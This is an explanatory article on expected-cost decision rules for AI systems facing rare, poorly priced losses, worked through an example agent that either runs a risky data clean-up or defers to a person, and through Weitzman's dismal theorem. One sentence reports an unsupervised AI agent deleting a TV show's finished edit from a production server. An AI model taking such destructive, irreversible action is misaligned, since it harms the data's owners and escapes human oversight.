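# Tail risk and expected-cost decisions in machine learning systems when the value of outcomes is poorly specified

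## The expected-cost rule and the numbers it needs

The expected cost of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its cost. Many automated systems choose the action with the lowest expected cost when deciding whether to block a card payment, order a scan, brake a car or let a software agent run a command. Machine learning is good at estimating the probabilities from data, but people have to supply the costs. For rare, severe outcomes, they often have no figure, only a guess, or a figure that measures something else.

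Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the expected-cost rule for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. Under this rule, a bank can be right to refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one costs much more than annoying a customer. Costs can also be things other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as they are all measured on one scale.

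### The threshold

Take a yes-or-no decision about an event that may be coming, such as a student dropping out of a course. Intervening when no dropout was coming is a false alarm and costs cFP (FP for false positive). Holding back when one was coming is a miss and costs cFN (FN for false negative). If the event has probability p, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP and holding back has an expected cost of p × cFN. Intervening is therefore at least as good whenever

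p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN).

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses this student as a test item. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the same formula in medicine, where it is credited to Pauker and Kassirer and dates from 1980. Under that formula, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds harm/(harm + benefit).

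The designer of a yes-or-no system has to get only one number right, the ratio of the two costs. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive constant doesn't change any decision, and that a two-by-two cost table has in effect a single degree of freedom.

| Cost of a miss, with a false alarm at 1 | Intervene once the probability reaches | Intervene at a probability of 1 in 10,000? |
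|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | No |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | No |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | No |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | Yes, barely |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | Yes |

If the event has a probability of 30%, the best decision is the same in every row of the table, so even an error of a factor of 100,000 in the designer's cost estimate doesn't change it. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the best decision changes partway down the table. The cost estimate matters most when the probability is small, which is also when people have the least experience to base it on.

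### The clean-up agent

One example will recur. An AI agent maintains a company's data. It can run a clean-up itself (ACT), which saves 1 unit, or leave the job to a person (HOLD), which is worth 0. With probability 1 in 10,000 the clean-up destroys records that nobody can restore, at a loss L, and nobody has told the agent what L is. ACT is then worth

1 − L/10,000,

which is zero when L is 10,000 units. Below that break-even loss the agent should run the clean-up, and above it the agent should leave the job alone. (Here the event to guard against is the destruction of the records, and HOLD is the precaution.) *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has the same rule for language-model agents in general: hand the case to a person when doing so costs less than the chance of being wrong times the cost of a wrong action.

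Some reported incidents are more serious than this example. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that had access to a production server and deleted a finished season.

### Where the costs come from

In the simplest systems, the costs are listed in a cost matrix, a table with a row for each action and a column for each true state of affairs. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, shows how to tune a classifier's threshold to such a table, but somebody still has to fill in the costs. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026), which derives thresholds for robots that either proceed or defer, does not estimate the costs and leaves them to the practitioner. It tries cost ratios from 0.5 to 20.

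*CATWAY* (2026) does fill in the table, for robots that must execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. Executing an unsafe command costs 20, lesser errors of execution cost 3 or 5, and asking about a perfectly clear command costs 1. If a command must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19. If executing an unsafe command cost 2,000 instead of 20, the limit would be 1 in 1,999. Whoever chose 20 accepted a risk of up to about 5% of an unsafe act, perhaps without realizing it.

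Systems that act over many steps instead use a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and they learn to maximise the total. Control engineers reverse the sign and call this number a cost, and utility theorists call the total a utility. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car loses 0.1 for each deceleration, 4 for each lane change and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v. At the target speed of 6 metres per second, the penalty for a crash is 36,500, equal to that for 9,125 lane changes. The formula is the same for any road user or obstacle the car hits.

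*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked published driving rewards against the uncontroversial judgement that leaving a car parked is better than driving it halfway and crashing. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison, seven ranked the crash higher. The paper also calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. Even for the strictest function, that rate was 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. This flaw is excusable in the one function that came from a racing game, but harder to excuse in the other eight.

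All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had set their reward weights by trial and error, adjusting them until the car learned to drive acceptably. Trial and error can correct the weight on jerky steering, which shows up in every run, but it is much less useful for correcting the weight on an outcome that seldom occurs in testing. Designers who want to see progress also have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. If the penalty reflects the true harm of a crash, the best policy for a learner that still drives badly may be never to move. Official standards don't supply a figure either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined several, including ISO 26262, and found no definition of safety that a designer could put into a reward function.

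For language models, the costs now come largely from a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score another model's outputs. Nobody writes down a cost. Raters choose the better of two outputs, and the network infers a scale from their choices. A disaster that follows one output in 10,000 will rarely appear in those comparisons, and each comparison records only which output is worse, not how many times worse.

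Many teams never choose values for these costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by how they evaluated their classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half the papers used it. Picking the classifier with the highest accuracy amounts to setting cFP equal to cFN, which in prostate screening means treating a missed cancer as equal to an unnecessary treatment.

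### Four kinds of poor specification

In one version of the student example, Yamin and colleagues replace the cost of unneeded support with the remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. This leaves no threshold, so the response they count as correct is to report the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. The clean-up agent cannot avoid a decision in this way. If it declines to decide, the job goes to a person, which is the same as choosing HOLD, so the agent has acted as though L were above 10,000.

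Often somebody can give a range of values. Flores and colleagues discuss a biopsy decision for which only thresholds between 5% and 20% are clinically relevant, which implies that a missed case is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The admissible set contains the values that the evidence does not rule out. Sometimes the range is enough to settle the decision. If L lies between 2,000 and 8,000, the clean-up should go ahead whatever the exact value. But if L lies between 2,000 and 500,000, the range includes the break-even point, and the agent needs another rule, such as guarding against the worst value in the set.

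Adding weights to the range turns it into a distribution. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a method for choosing between alert systems, takes a minimum and a maximum cost ratio and a density over the values between them. People also adopt distributions without noticing, for example when they use the Brier score, a popular score for probability forecasts that averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Flores and colleagues restate an old result that the Brier score equals the average excess cost when the false alarm's share of the two costs, cFP/(cFP + cFN), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That distribution puts only about one part in 10,000 of its weight on cases where a miss is more than 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Log loss, the other common score, puts more weight on lopsided costs. For unknown quantities in general, Kamalaruban and Williamson (2018), in *Minimax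 Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification*, give the textbook advice to average over the values if you have some prior idea of how likely they are, and to plan for the worst if you have none.

A mistaken proxy is more misleading than a missing number because it looks precise but measures something else. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, at least 13 rewarded behaviour that tends to accompany good driving rather than good driving itself. One penalised lane changes, which also discourages changing lanes to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Leaving an outcome out of the reward has a similar effect because it gives that outcome a value of zero. In the clean-up example, suppose the agent's software values lost records at their storage cost, say 40 units. ACT then comes out at 0.996, and the agent can't detect the error from the calculation.

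### Probability, value and utility

The probability of the disaster and the size of L are multiplied together in the sum, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the result. Engineers could estimate the probability by running the clean-up on a million copies of the database and counting the failures, but they could not learn L this way, because it depends on how much the company minds losing its records.

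Keeping probabilities separate from costs takes some care. Yamin and colleagues first ask a model for the probability without mentioning costs, and only then vary the costs. Training can also blur the distinction. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that a standard way of fitting scores to pairwise preferences can distort a model's estimates of what will happen. Extreme probabilities pose a separate problem. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines systems that either act automatically or send a case for review. When a wrong action cost 100 times as much as a review, a threshold fitted to past data depended on a handful of errors. For one model, the fitted threshold led to a cost of 0.90 per case on new data, compared with 0.59 for the threshold computed directly from the costs.

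Expected value also differs from expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, scaled so that a rational chooser maximises its expectation, and money is not scaled this way. Suppose the company owns assets worth 20,000 units of money, and the lost records are worth 9,000. In expected money, ACT is better by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. But if the company's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, a common assumption under which each further loss hurts more than the last, losing 9,000 lowers utility about 12,000 times as much as gaining 1 raises it, and HOLD is better. The 12,000 already includes the company's aversion to risk. From here on, L is measured in utility, so an agent that marks ACT down again merely because the outcome is risky counts the same aversion twice. Whether it should mark ACT down because nobody knows L is a separate question.

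Choices between gambles can reveal utilities, which is how Knox and colleagues exposed flaws in the driving rewards. A data owner who would accept a risk of at most 1 in 60,000 to run the clean-up is in effect setting L at 60,000.

### Light and heavy tails

Much of the argument about caution depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman asks an audience to picture 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. Many of the students are probably around six feet tall, but one is probably a celebrity with a million followers. Height has a light tail, so a surprisingly large total means many slightly large values, whereas follower counts have a heavy tail, so a single enormous value can account for nearly all of the total.

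*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of any exponential distribution, and light-tailed otherwise. Equivalently, a random variable X is heavy-tailed if its moment generating function, the expectation of e to the power tX, is infinite for every positive t. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

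In a power-law tail, the best-known kind of heavy tail, the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. With α = 2, a loss is a hundredth as likely to exceed 10x as to exceed x. With α = 1 it is a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of losses adds as much to the mean as the range before it, and the total grows without limit. The mean is finite only if α exceeds 1.

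A heavy-tailed distribution can have a finite mean. For example, the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed and has mean exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm.

If L is fixed, the clean-up has two possible outcomes and essentially no tail. A tail appears when L has a distribution, either because some lost records matter far more than others or because nobody knows how much the records matter.

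## Averaging over an unknown loss

Suppose the clean-up agent has no figure for L but does have a probability distribution over it, perhaps from asking several people in the company what the records are worth. Averaging the value of ACT, 1 − L/10,000, over the distribution gives

1 − E[L]/10,000,

where E[L] is the mean of L. Nothing else about the distribution appears in the result, so an agent that maximises expected utility can put the mean in place of the unknown loss and carry on as if the mean were certain.

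Being unsure about L is not by itself a reason for caution. ACT is worth 0.7 if L is certainly 3,000, if L is equally likely to be 1,000 or 5,000, or if L has a 99% chance of being 1,000 and a 1% chance of being 201,000, because the mean of L is 3,000 in each case.

The same holds for systems that act over many steps. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximizing expected reward over a distribution of reward functions amounts to planning with the average reward function. Their method estimates how uncertain a robot should be about its designer's intentions, and averaging would have ignored that uncertainty, so they used a more cautious rule.

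Averaging can still look cautious, because the mean of a lopsided distribution can be far above the best guess. Suppose the data owner guesses 2,000, give or take a factor of six, and the agent treats this as a lognormal distribution with a median of 2,000 and a geometric standard deviation of 6. The mean is then about 10,000, which is the break-even loss. An agent that used the guess itself would value ACT at 0.8, while an agent that used the mean would be indifferent. Widening the distribution affects the decision only if it changes the mean, and it raises the mean when the median stays fixed at the guess.

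### When the mean is not enough

The calculation assumes that the size of the loss is independent of its probability. Suppose nine in ten of the company's databases are ordinary, with records worth 1,000 and a 1 in 20,000 chance of destruction. The rest are old systems, with records worth 21,000 and an 11 in 20,000 chance of destruction. The average loss is still 3,000 and the average probability is still 1 in 10,000, so multiplying them gives ACT the same value of 0.7. But more than half of the disasters happen in the old systems, so the true expected loss per clean-up is 1.2, and ACT is worth −0.2 to an agent that can't tell the databases apart. The agent needs to use the mean loss given that a disaster has happened, which is 12,000 here.

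In *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models*, Blier-Wong (2026) simulated a million insurance policies, where those with more claims also tended to have larger ones. Pooling all the claims overstated the mean of the underlying severity distribution by about 25%, because policies with more claims carried more weight in the average. The pooled average is still the right one to multiply by the average number of claims when estimating the total cost of claims.

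Past data can also mislead in the other direction. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) warns that the training examples with known costs are not representative of all examples. If staff have run the clean-up only on databases they thought unimportant, the recorded losses will understate those for other databases.

The mean of L is also not enough if the agent can learn more about L. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent can replace uncertain rewards with their average only if it cannot learn more about them. Suppose the agent can ask somebody who knows L. If L is either 1,000 or 5,000, no answer could change the decision, so asking is worth nothing. If L has a 1% chance of being 201,000, the agent can ask and then avoid the clean-up in that case, which raises its expected value from 0.7 to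 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.191 units, even though the mean of L is the same in both cases. Asking is less valuable if the respondent sometimes gets L wrong. Once the agent has learned all it can, it averages over the remaining uncertainty.

Averaging is harder when the uncertainty is about whose values to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that preferences determine a utility function only up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to one candidate utility function shifts every option's average equally, so the best option stays the same, but multiplying the function by a positive constant changes its weight in the average and can change which option is best.

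Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the values of an operations manager and a compliance officer. The manager considers losing the records 2,000 times as bad as the clean-up is good, and the officer considers it 50,000 times as bad.

| What the agent sets to 1 for both people | ACT for the manager | ACT for the officer | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The saving from a clean-up | 0.8 | −4 | −1.6 | HOLD |
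| The loss of the records | 0.0004 | −0.00008 | 0.00016 | ACT |

The agent's choice differs between the rows, although neither person's preferences do. Boutilier (2003) examined this problem for agents that average over possible utility functions, a rule called expected expected utility, and looked for the conditions under which the rule gives sensible decisions. Hours can serve as a common unit when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as how long it would take to rebuild the records, but when it is about two people's priorities or two moral views, their preferences alone don't supply one. Treating L as a single unknown, with the saving fixed at 1, assumes that someone has already chosen the scale.

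The scale also matters when a program infers rewards by watching an expert. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the set of them is unbounded because multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a program can find the policy that does best on average over a bounded part of that set by planning with the part's centroid, or average point. The result depends on how one draws the boundary. The paper also shows that a popular choice, which gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1, still makes some behaviours more likely than others before the program has seen any data.

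### A Pareto distribution for L

Suppose that L is independent of the chance of disaster, that nobody can tell the agent more about L, and that the scale is settled. Let L follow a Pareto distribution, a simple power law, with a minimum of 1,000. The chance that L exceeds x is (1,000/x)^α, and the mean is 1,000 × α/(α − 1) if α > 1 and infinite otherwise.

| Tail index α | Median of L | Chance that L exceeds 10,000 | Mean of L | Value of ACT | Choice |
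|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,414 | 1% | 2,000 | 0.8 | ACT |
| 1.5 | 1,587 | 3% | 3,000 | 0.7 | ACT |
| 1.2 | 1,782 | 6% | 6,000 | 0.4 | ACT |
| 1.1 | 1,878 | 8% | 11,000 | −0.1 | HOLD |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10% | infinite | minus infinity | HOLD |

The median barely changes from row to row and is always far below the break-even loss of 10,000, so an agent that used the median would run the clean-up every time. With an index of 1.1, there is a 92% chance that L is small enough to make ACT the right choice, but HOLD is still better on average because the losses in the other 8% of cases are so large. The better choice switches from HOLD to ACT when the index rises above 10/9, or about 1.11.

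With an index of 1, the expected loss is infinite however unlikely the disaster is. Even if engineers made the clean-up so safe that it destroyed records only once in a trillion runs, the agent could never run it, or do anything else with any chance of destroying the records.

### Capping the loss

One natural response is that no real loss is unlimited. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of such distributions in environmental economics, states that upper bounds must exist in practice, and that an infinite estimate just means the data contain few or no observations near the bound. Researchers therefore sometimes impose a bound.

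Suppose the agent counts every loss above some cap C as exactly C. With an index of 1, the mean becomes

1,000 × (1 + ln(C/1,000)).

The mean grows slowly, by about 2,300 for every tenfold increase in the cap, C. The agent should run the clean-up if C is 1 million, where the mean is about 7,900, but not if C is 100 million, where it is about 12,500. The decision changes near C = 8.1 million, and it is hard to tell whether C is above or below that value from data with few or no observations near the cap.

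The way the programmer applies the cap can also matter. Instead of counting losses above C as C, the software could discard them and rescale the remaining probabilities. The agent's choice then changes at a cap of about 22 million. With a cap of 10 million, the agent leaves the clean-up to a person if the software counts larger losses as C, but runs it if the software discards them.

The problem remains even when the mean is finite. With an index of 1.1, the mean is 11,000 without a cap, but any cap below 10 trillion brings it under 10,000. The HOLD in the table therefore depends on losses more than 10 trillion times as large as the saving from one clean-up. If a clean-up saves $10 of work, such a loss would exceed $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, and it's hard to believe that a company's records could be worth that much.

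Sometimes there is a good reason for a particular cap. A company can't lose more than everything it has, and if that comes to 1 million units, the agent should run the clean-up with either index. But if the destroyed records include customers' medical histories, the customers' losses may count as well, and the cap should be higher. Choosing a cap therefore largely means choosing whose losses to include. A bounded utility function would also set a cap, but somebody would still have to choose the bound.

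### Estimating the mean from data

The company could try to avoid these assumptions by collecting loss figures and averaging them. This works well for light-tailed quantities, but it needs an impractical amount of data when the tail index is close to 1.

In a sample of n losses from a power law, the largest is typically of the order of n^(1/α). When α is less than 2, this one loss is large enough to dominate the error in the total, so that error also grows like n^(1/α). Dividing by n to get an average gives an error that shrinks like

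n^−(1 − 1/α).

For a normal distribution, the error in the sample mean shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. With a tail index of 1.5, halving it takes eight times as much. With an index of 1.1, the error shrinks like n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2^11 times as much data, or about 2,000 times. In that case, a company with 50 loss figures would need about 100,000 to halve its error.

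Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, compared how quickly the averages of different distributions stabilize. For a Pareto distribution with an index of 3, which has a finite variance, the average of 543 observations is as stable as the average of 30 from a normal distribution. At an index of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the Pareto requires over a billion more observations than the normal distribution.

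Most sample averages are also too low, because most samples contain none of the rare, enormous losses that account for much of the mean. With an index of 1.1, half of all samples of 100 losses average less than about 5,000, although the true mean is 11,000. A sample would need tens of billions of losses before its average was more likely than not to exceed 10,000 and so lead to the right choice.

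The largest recorded loss is also a poor guide to the size of future losses. With an index of 1.1, losses above any level of at least 1,000 average 11 times that level. If the worst loss so far was 100,000, the next one to exceed it has an expected size of 1.1 million. Conte and Kelly contrast this with the 100-metre dash, in which new records are typically close to the old ones.

Estimating the tail index first and computing the mean from it works better. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends this because errors in the estimated index are approximately normal in large samples. Applied to wars that killed more than 10,000 people, the method gave a mean three to four times the average of the recorded wars, and 96% of those wars were below the estimated mean.

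Even this method needs a lot of data for the clean-up agent. The standard error of the usual estimate of the index is α/√n, so it is 0.11 with 100 losses and an estimate of 1.1. An index one standard error higher gives a mean below 6,000, and an index one standard error lower gives an infinite mean. The company would need about 39,000 losses to put an estimate of 1.1 two standard errors away from the break-even index of 1.11. That is far fewer than tens of billions, but the method assumes that the power law holds exactly for losses far larger than any on record, and the calculation about the cap gives good reason to doubt this.

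### Infinite and undefined expectations

The classic example of an infinite expectation is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n if that takes n tosses. Each possible value of n adds 1 to the expected payout, so the total is infinite.

If ACT has an expected value of minus infinity and HOLD is worth 0, the expected-cost rule selects HOLD. But suppose the person who then takes over the job has a 1 in a million chance of destroying the records. HOLD is then also worth minus infinity, and the rule no longer ranks HOLD above ACT, even though HOLD is 100 times safer.

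Philosophers have proposed several repairs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Colyvan's rule takes the difference in utility between the options in each state, weights it by that state's probability, and adds up the results. If the person would destroy the records only in situations where the agent would too, this rule favours HOLD. If they would destroy them in different situations, the sum contains an infinite loss on each side and is again undefined. Meacham's version sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares them in that order, which favours HOLD in both cases.

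Some gambles have no expected value, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, the payoffs alternate between gains and losses of growing size. The contributions to the expectation are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, and adding them in a different order can give any total. The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so it is clearly better, but the expected-utility rule can't rank it higher.

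The clean-up could have the same problem if destroying the records might also do enormous good, for instance by removing data that thieves would otherwise steal. If the possible gains and the possible losses both have a tail index of 1 or less, the expectation is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails on both sides. The average of a million Cauchy draws is as widely scattered as a single draw, so averaging more data doesn't help.

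Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, stresses that a prospect with any nonzero probability of a Pasadena game also has an undefined expectation. Wilkinson takes seriously the objection that such a game is physically impossible and deserves a probability of exactly zero, but argues on other grounds that the total value of humanity's future has an undefined expectation. None of the repairs available at the time could rank such prospects, so Wilkinson proposed a new one.

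Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. If the threshold is above 1 in 10,000, the agent ignores the disaster and always runs the clean-up. If the threshold is lower, the agent ignores only the largest losses. With a tail index of 1, the choice flips when the ignored losses have a combined probability of about 1 in 220 million, so the threshold determines the choice, as the cap did.

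An agent's software will do something even when the rule gives no answer. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a test of whether one number is greater than another returns false if both are minus infinity or if either is undefined. A program that runs the clean-up only when ACT scores higher than HOLD will therefore leave the job to a person, while one that leaves the job to a person only when HOLD scores higher will run the clean-up.

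## How ignorance of scale makes tails heavy: Weitzman's theorem

With a Pareto distribution, L has an infinite mean if the tail index is 1 or less, but the company may see no reason to expect a power law. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Weitzman showed that heavy tails can arise without a power-law assumption. If people start from a light-tailed distribution and account for not knowing how spread out it is, the distribution they should use for prediction has a heavy tail. Weitzman developed the argument to analyze climate policy and called the result the dismal theorem.

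### From a normal distribution to an infinite price

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time roughly two centuries away. Consumption is 1 now and C later, net of climate damage. The uncertain quantity is Y = ln C. If later consumption is 90% below today's level, Y is −2.3, and if it is 99% below, Y is −4.6.

People in the model have constant relative risk aversion, so their utility from consumption C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures how strongly they dislike risk. Marginal utility, the utility added by one more unit of consumption, is then C^−η. With η = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much after a 99% loss of consumption as it is today.

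The theorem concerns how much present consumption society should give up for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. This price is

β × E[C^−η] = β × E[exp(−ηY)],

where β discounts the future. The expectation is the moment generating function of Y at the point −η, so the price is finite only if the probability of very low values of Y falls fast enough. (The same function decides whether some robust decision rules based on KL divergence give a finite answer.)

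If Y is normal with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, the price is β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

Now suppose people know μ but not s. They need a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs about s before they see data. Weitzman makes the prior proportional to s^−k, because only this form leads to the same decisions whatever units people measure in. A larger k puts less weight on large values of s. People then see n independent observations of Y. When s is large, each observation multiplies the weight on s by a factor proportional to 1/s, so the updated weight falls like s^−(n+k).

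Averaging the normal distribution over these weights gives a predictive density for the next value, y, that is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with power-law tails. Far from the centre its density falls like |y|^−(n+k), which corresponds to a tail index of n + k − 1.

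The price is now infinite, however large n and k are, because the price for a given s grows like exp(η²s²/2), while the weight on s falls only like s^−(n+k), so the average over s diverges. In Weitzman's account, the probability of a disaster falls polynomially with its scale, while its effect on marginal utility grows exponentially and eventually outweighs the fall in probability.

Schwarz proved in a 1999 dissertation that an unknown scale produces power-law tails for a very wide class of starting distributions, not just the normal, and the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still presents the theorem in this general form. The class even includes distributions with hard limits. If Y is always within two standard deviations of its mean, but we don't know the standard deviation, we don't know the limits either.

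### What more data does

For the clean-up agent, the uncertain quantity is ln L. Suppose it is normal and the median of L is 2,000. If the company knows that the geometric standard deviation is 4, the mean of L is about 5,200 and ACT is worth 0.48. But if the company estimated this value from past losses, with k = 1, ln L has a Student-t distribution and the mean of L is infinite.

As with the Pareto distribution, counting losses above a cap as equal to the cap makes the mean finite, and the choice then depends on the cap. The cap at which the choice changes depends on how many past losses the company has seen.

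| Past losses behind the estimate | Cap above which HOLD is better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 370,000 |
| 10 | About 50 million |
| 30 | More than 10^33 |
| Scale known exactly | None |

If a clean-up saves $10 of work, the first cap is $3.7 million, an amount many companies could lose. The second is about $500 million. The third is far more than the world economy produces in a year, so with 30 past losses the infinite mean is no practical reason for a company to be cautious.

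The uncapped mean is still infinite after any finite number of observations. The capped mean approaches the true figure of 5,200 as the company collects more data under a fixed cap, but it grows without limit if the cap rises while the data stay fixed. Weitzman calls this pointwise but non-uniform convergence, and accepts that conventional analysis works when n + k is large enough relative to the limit on losses. The difficult cases are those with few observations and no good idea of the limit.

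Ordinary observations mostly reveal the middle of a distribution. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman fitted a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two judgements about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet. Both gave a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 7 in 10 million under the normal distribution and 1.4% under the Pareto, 20,000 times as high.

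### Putting a limit on the catastrophe

To get a finite price, Weitzman places a floor, D, under consumption, which stands for the death of society. The floor depends on a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against small risks of death. With λ = 100, a person wants an extra 1% of consumption to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Weitzman treats 100 as a rough figure for an individual and expects the figure for a whole civilisation to be much higher. The floor is

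D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

With η = 2, the floor is about 0.01 if λ is 100 and about 0.001 if λ is 1,000. An analyst therefore has to consider losses of 99% or 99.9% of consumption before cutting off the tail. The formal theorem states that, in this model, the price is finite for any given λ, but for any given n and k it grows without limit as λ grows.

The choice of λ can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Weitzman calculates that with λ = 1,000 and η = 2, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same calculation gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The cap on L affects the clean-up agent's calculation in the same way.

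Critics objected that a model with an infinite result must be wrong. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that anyone can remove the infinity by bounding the utility function or trimming the distribution, but the answer then depends on obscure details of the bound or the trimming. This reply is convincing when n is small, but the table above shows that it is no longer convincing for the clean-up agent once the company has data on a few dozen relevant losses.

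### Infinite prices and finite spending

Society may be willing to pay a high price for the first unit of protection without spending a large amount in total. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, argue that society should devote only a finite amount to protection against climate change, even in settings where Weitzman's price applies. Karp raised a similar objection in 2009.

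Suppose future consumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being zero and otherwise equals today's, with η = 2 and no discounting. The marginal value of storage is infinite when society has stored nothing, because whatever it stores might be all that anyone has. This value falls quickly as society stores more, and the best amount to store is only about 3% of present consumption.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it settles the matter, because it assumes the stored consumption is certain to reach the future. Cutting emissions makes a catastrophe less likely without guaranteeing anybody a minimum. Millner therefore lets the amount spent on prevention, a, change the distribution of warming, T. The density of T falls like T^−g(a), and consumption falls like T^−γ as warming increases. Expected utility is then finite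 only if

g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1).

The harm from warming grows like T to the power γ(η − 1), and the tail index of T is g(a) − 1, so the condition requires the tail index to exceed γ(η − 1). Millner takes γ = 2 from DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, and g = 2 from a simple theory of climate feedbacks. With these values the condition holds only if η is below 1.5, but DICE uses η = 2. With γ = 6.7, which Millner takes from a later Weitzman paper, η has to be below 1.15.

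If spending can thin the tail enough to satisfy the condition, society should spend at least that much, and total willingness to pay is finite. If no amount of spending can do this, the total is infinite as well. Both outcomes are possible, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how much society should spend.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem contains no policies. The expected loss from asteroids might be infinite, but if no policy could stop the worst ones, they would not affect any decision. Nordhaus contrasts this with cases where the tail does affect the decision, such as a building code that sets how far houses must stand from a fault line. As planners consider rarer and larger earthquakes, the best distance might settle at some value or keep increasing. Nordhaus calls the second case strong tail dominance and argues that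 the theorem needs very strong assumptions to produce it.

Millner answers the general objection by adding a policy. The clean-up agent already has one because it can avoid the disaster by choosing HOLD, so the loss doesn't cancel out when its options are compared.

### Doubts about the distribution

Weitzman's prior is also open to question. Millner sees no good argument that consumption growth has the kind of scale parameter Weitzman needs, and points out that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior for s. The tail of the predictive distribution then falls faster than any power law.

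In the normal example, however, this change doesn't make the price finite. The price for a given s grows like exp(η²s²/2), which is faster than either an exponential or a power-law prior shrinks. A hard upper limit on s would make the price finite, but someone would have to justify the limit.

Nordhaus instead suggests a limit on warming, reading data from an Antarctic ice core as implying that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't warm the climate by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already argued that such a limit would not remove the problem, because nobody knows how much harm extreme warming would do. Millner agrees, and criticises standard damage functions under which people still consume something when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. The clean-up agent's situation is similar, because the known number of records in the database limits how many it can destroy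 but not how much their loss would matter.

### The utility function

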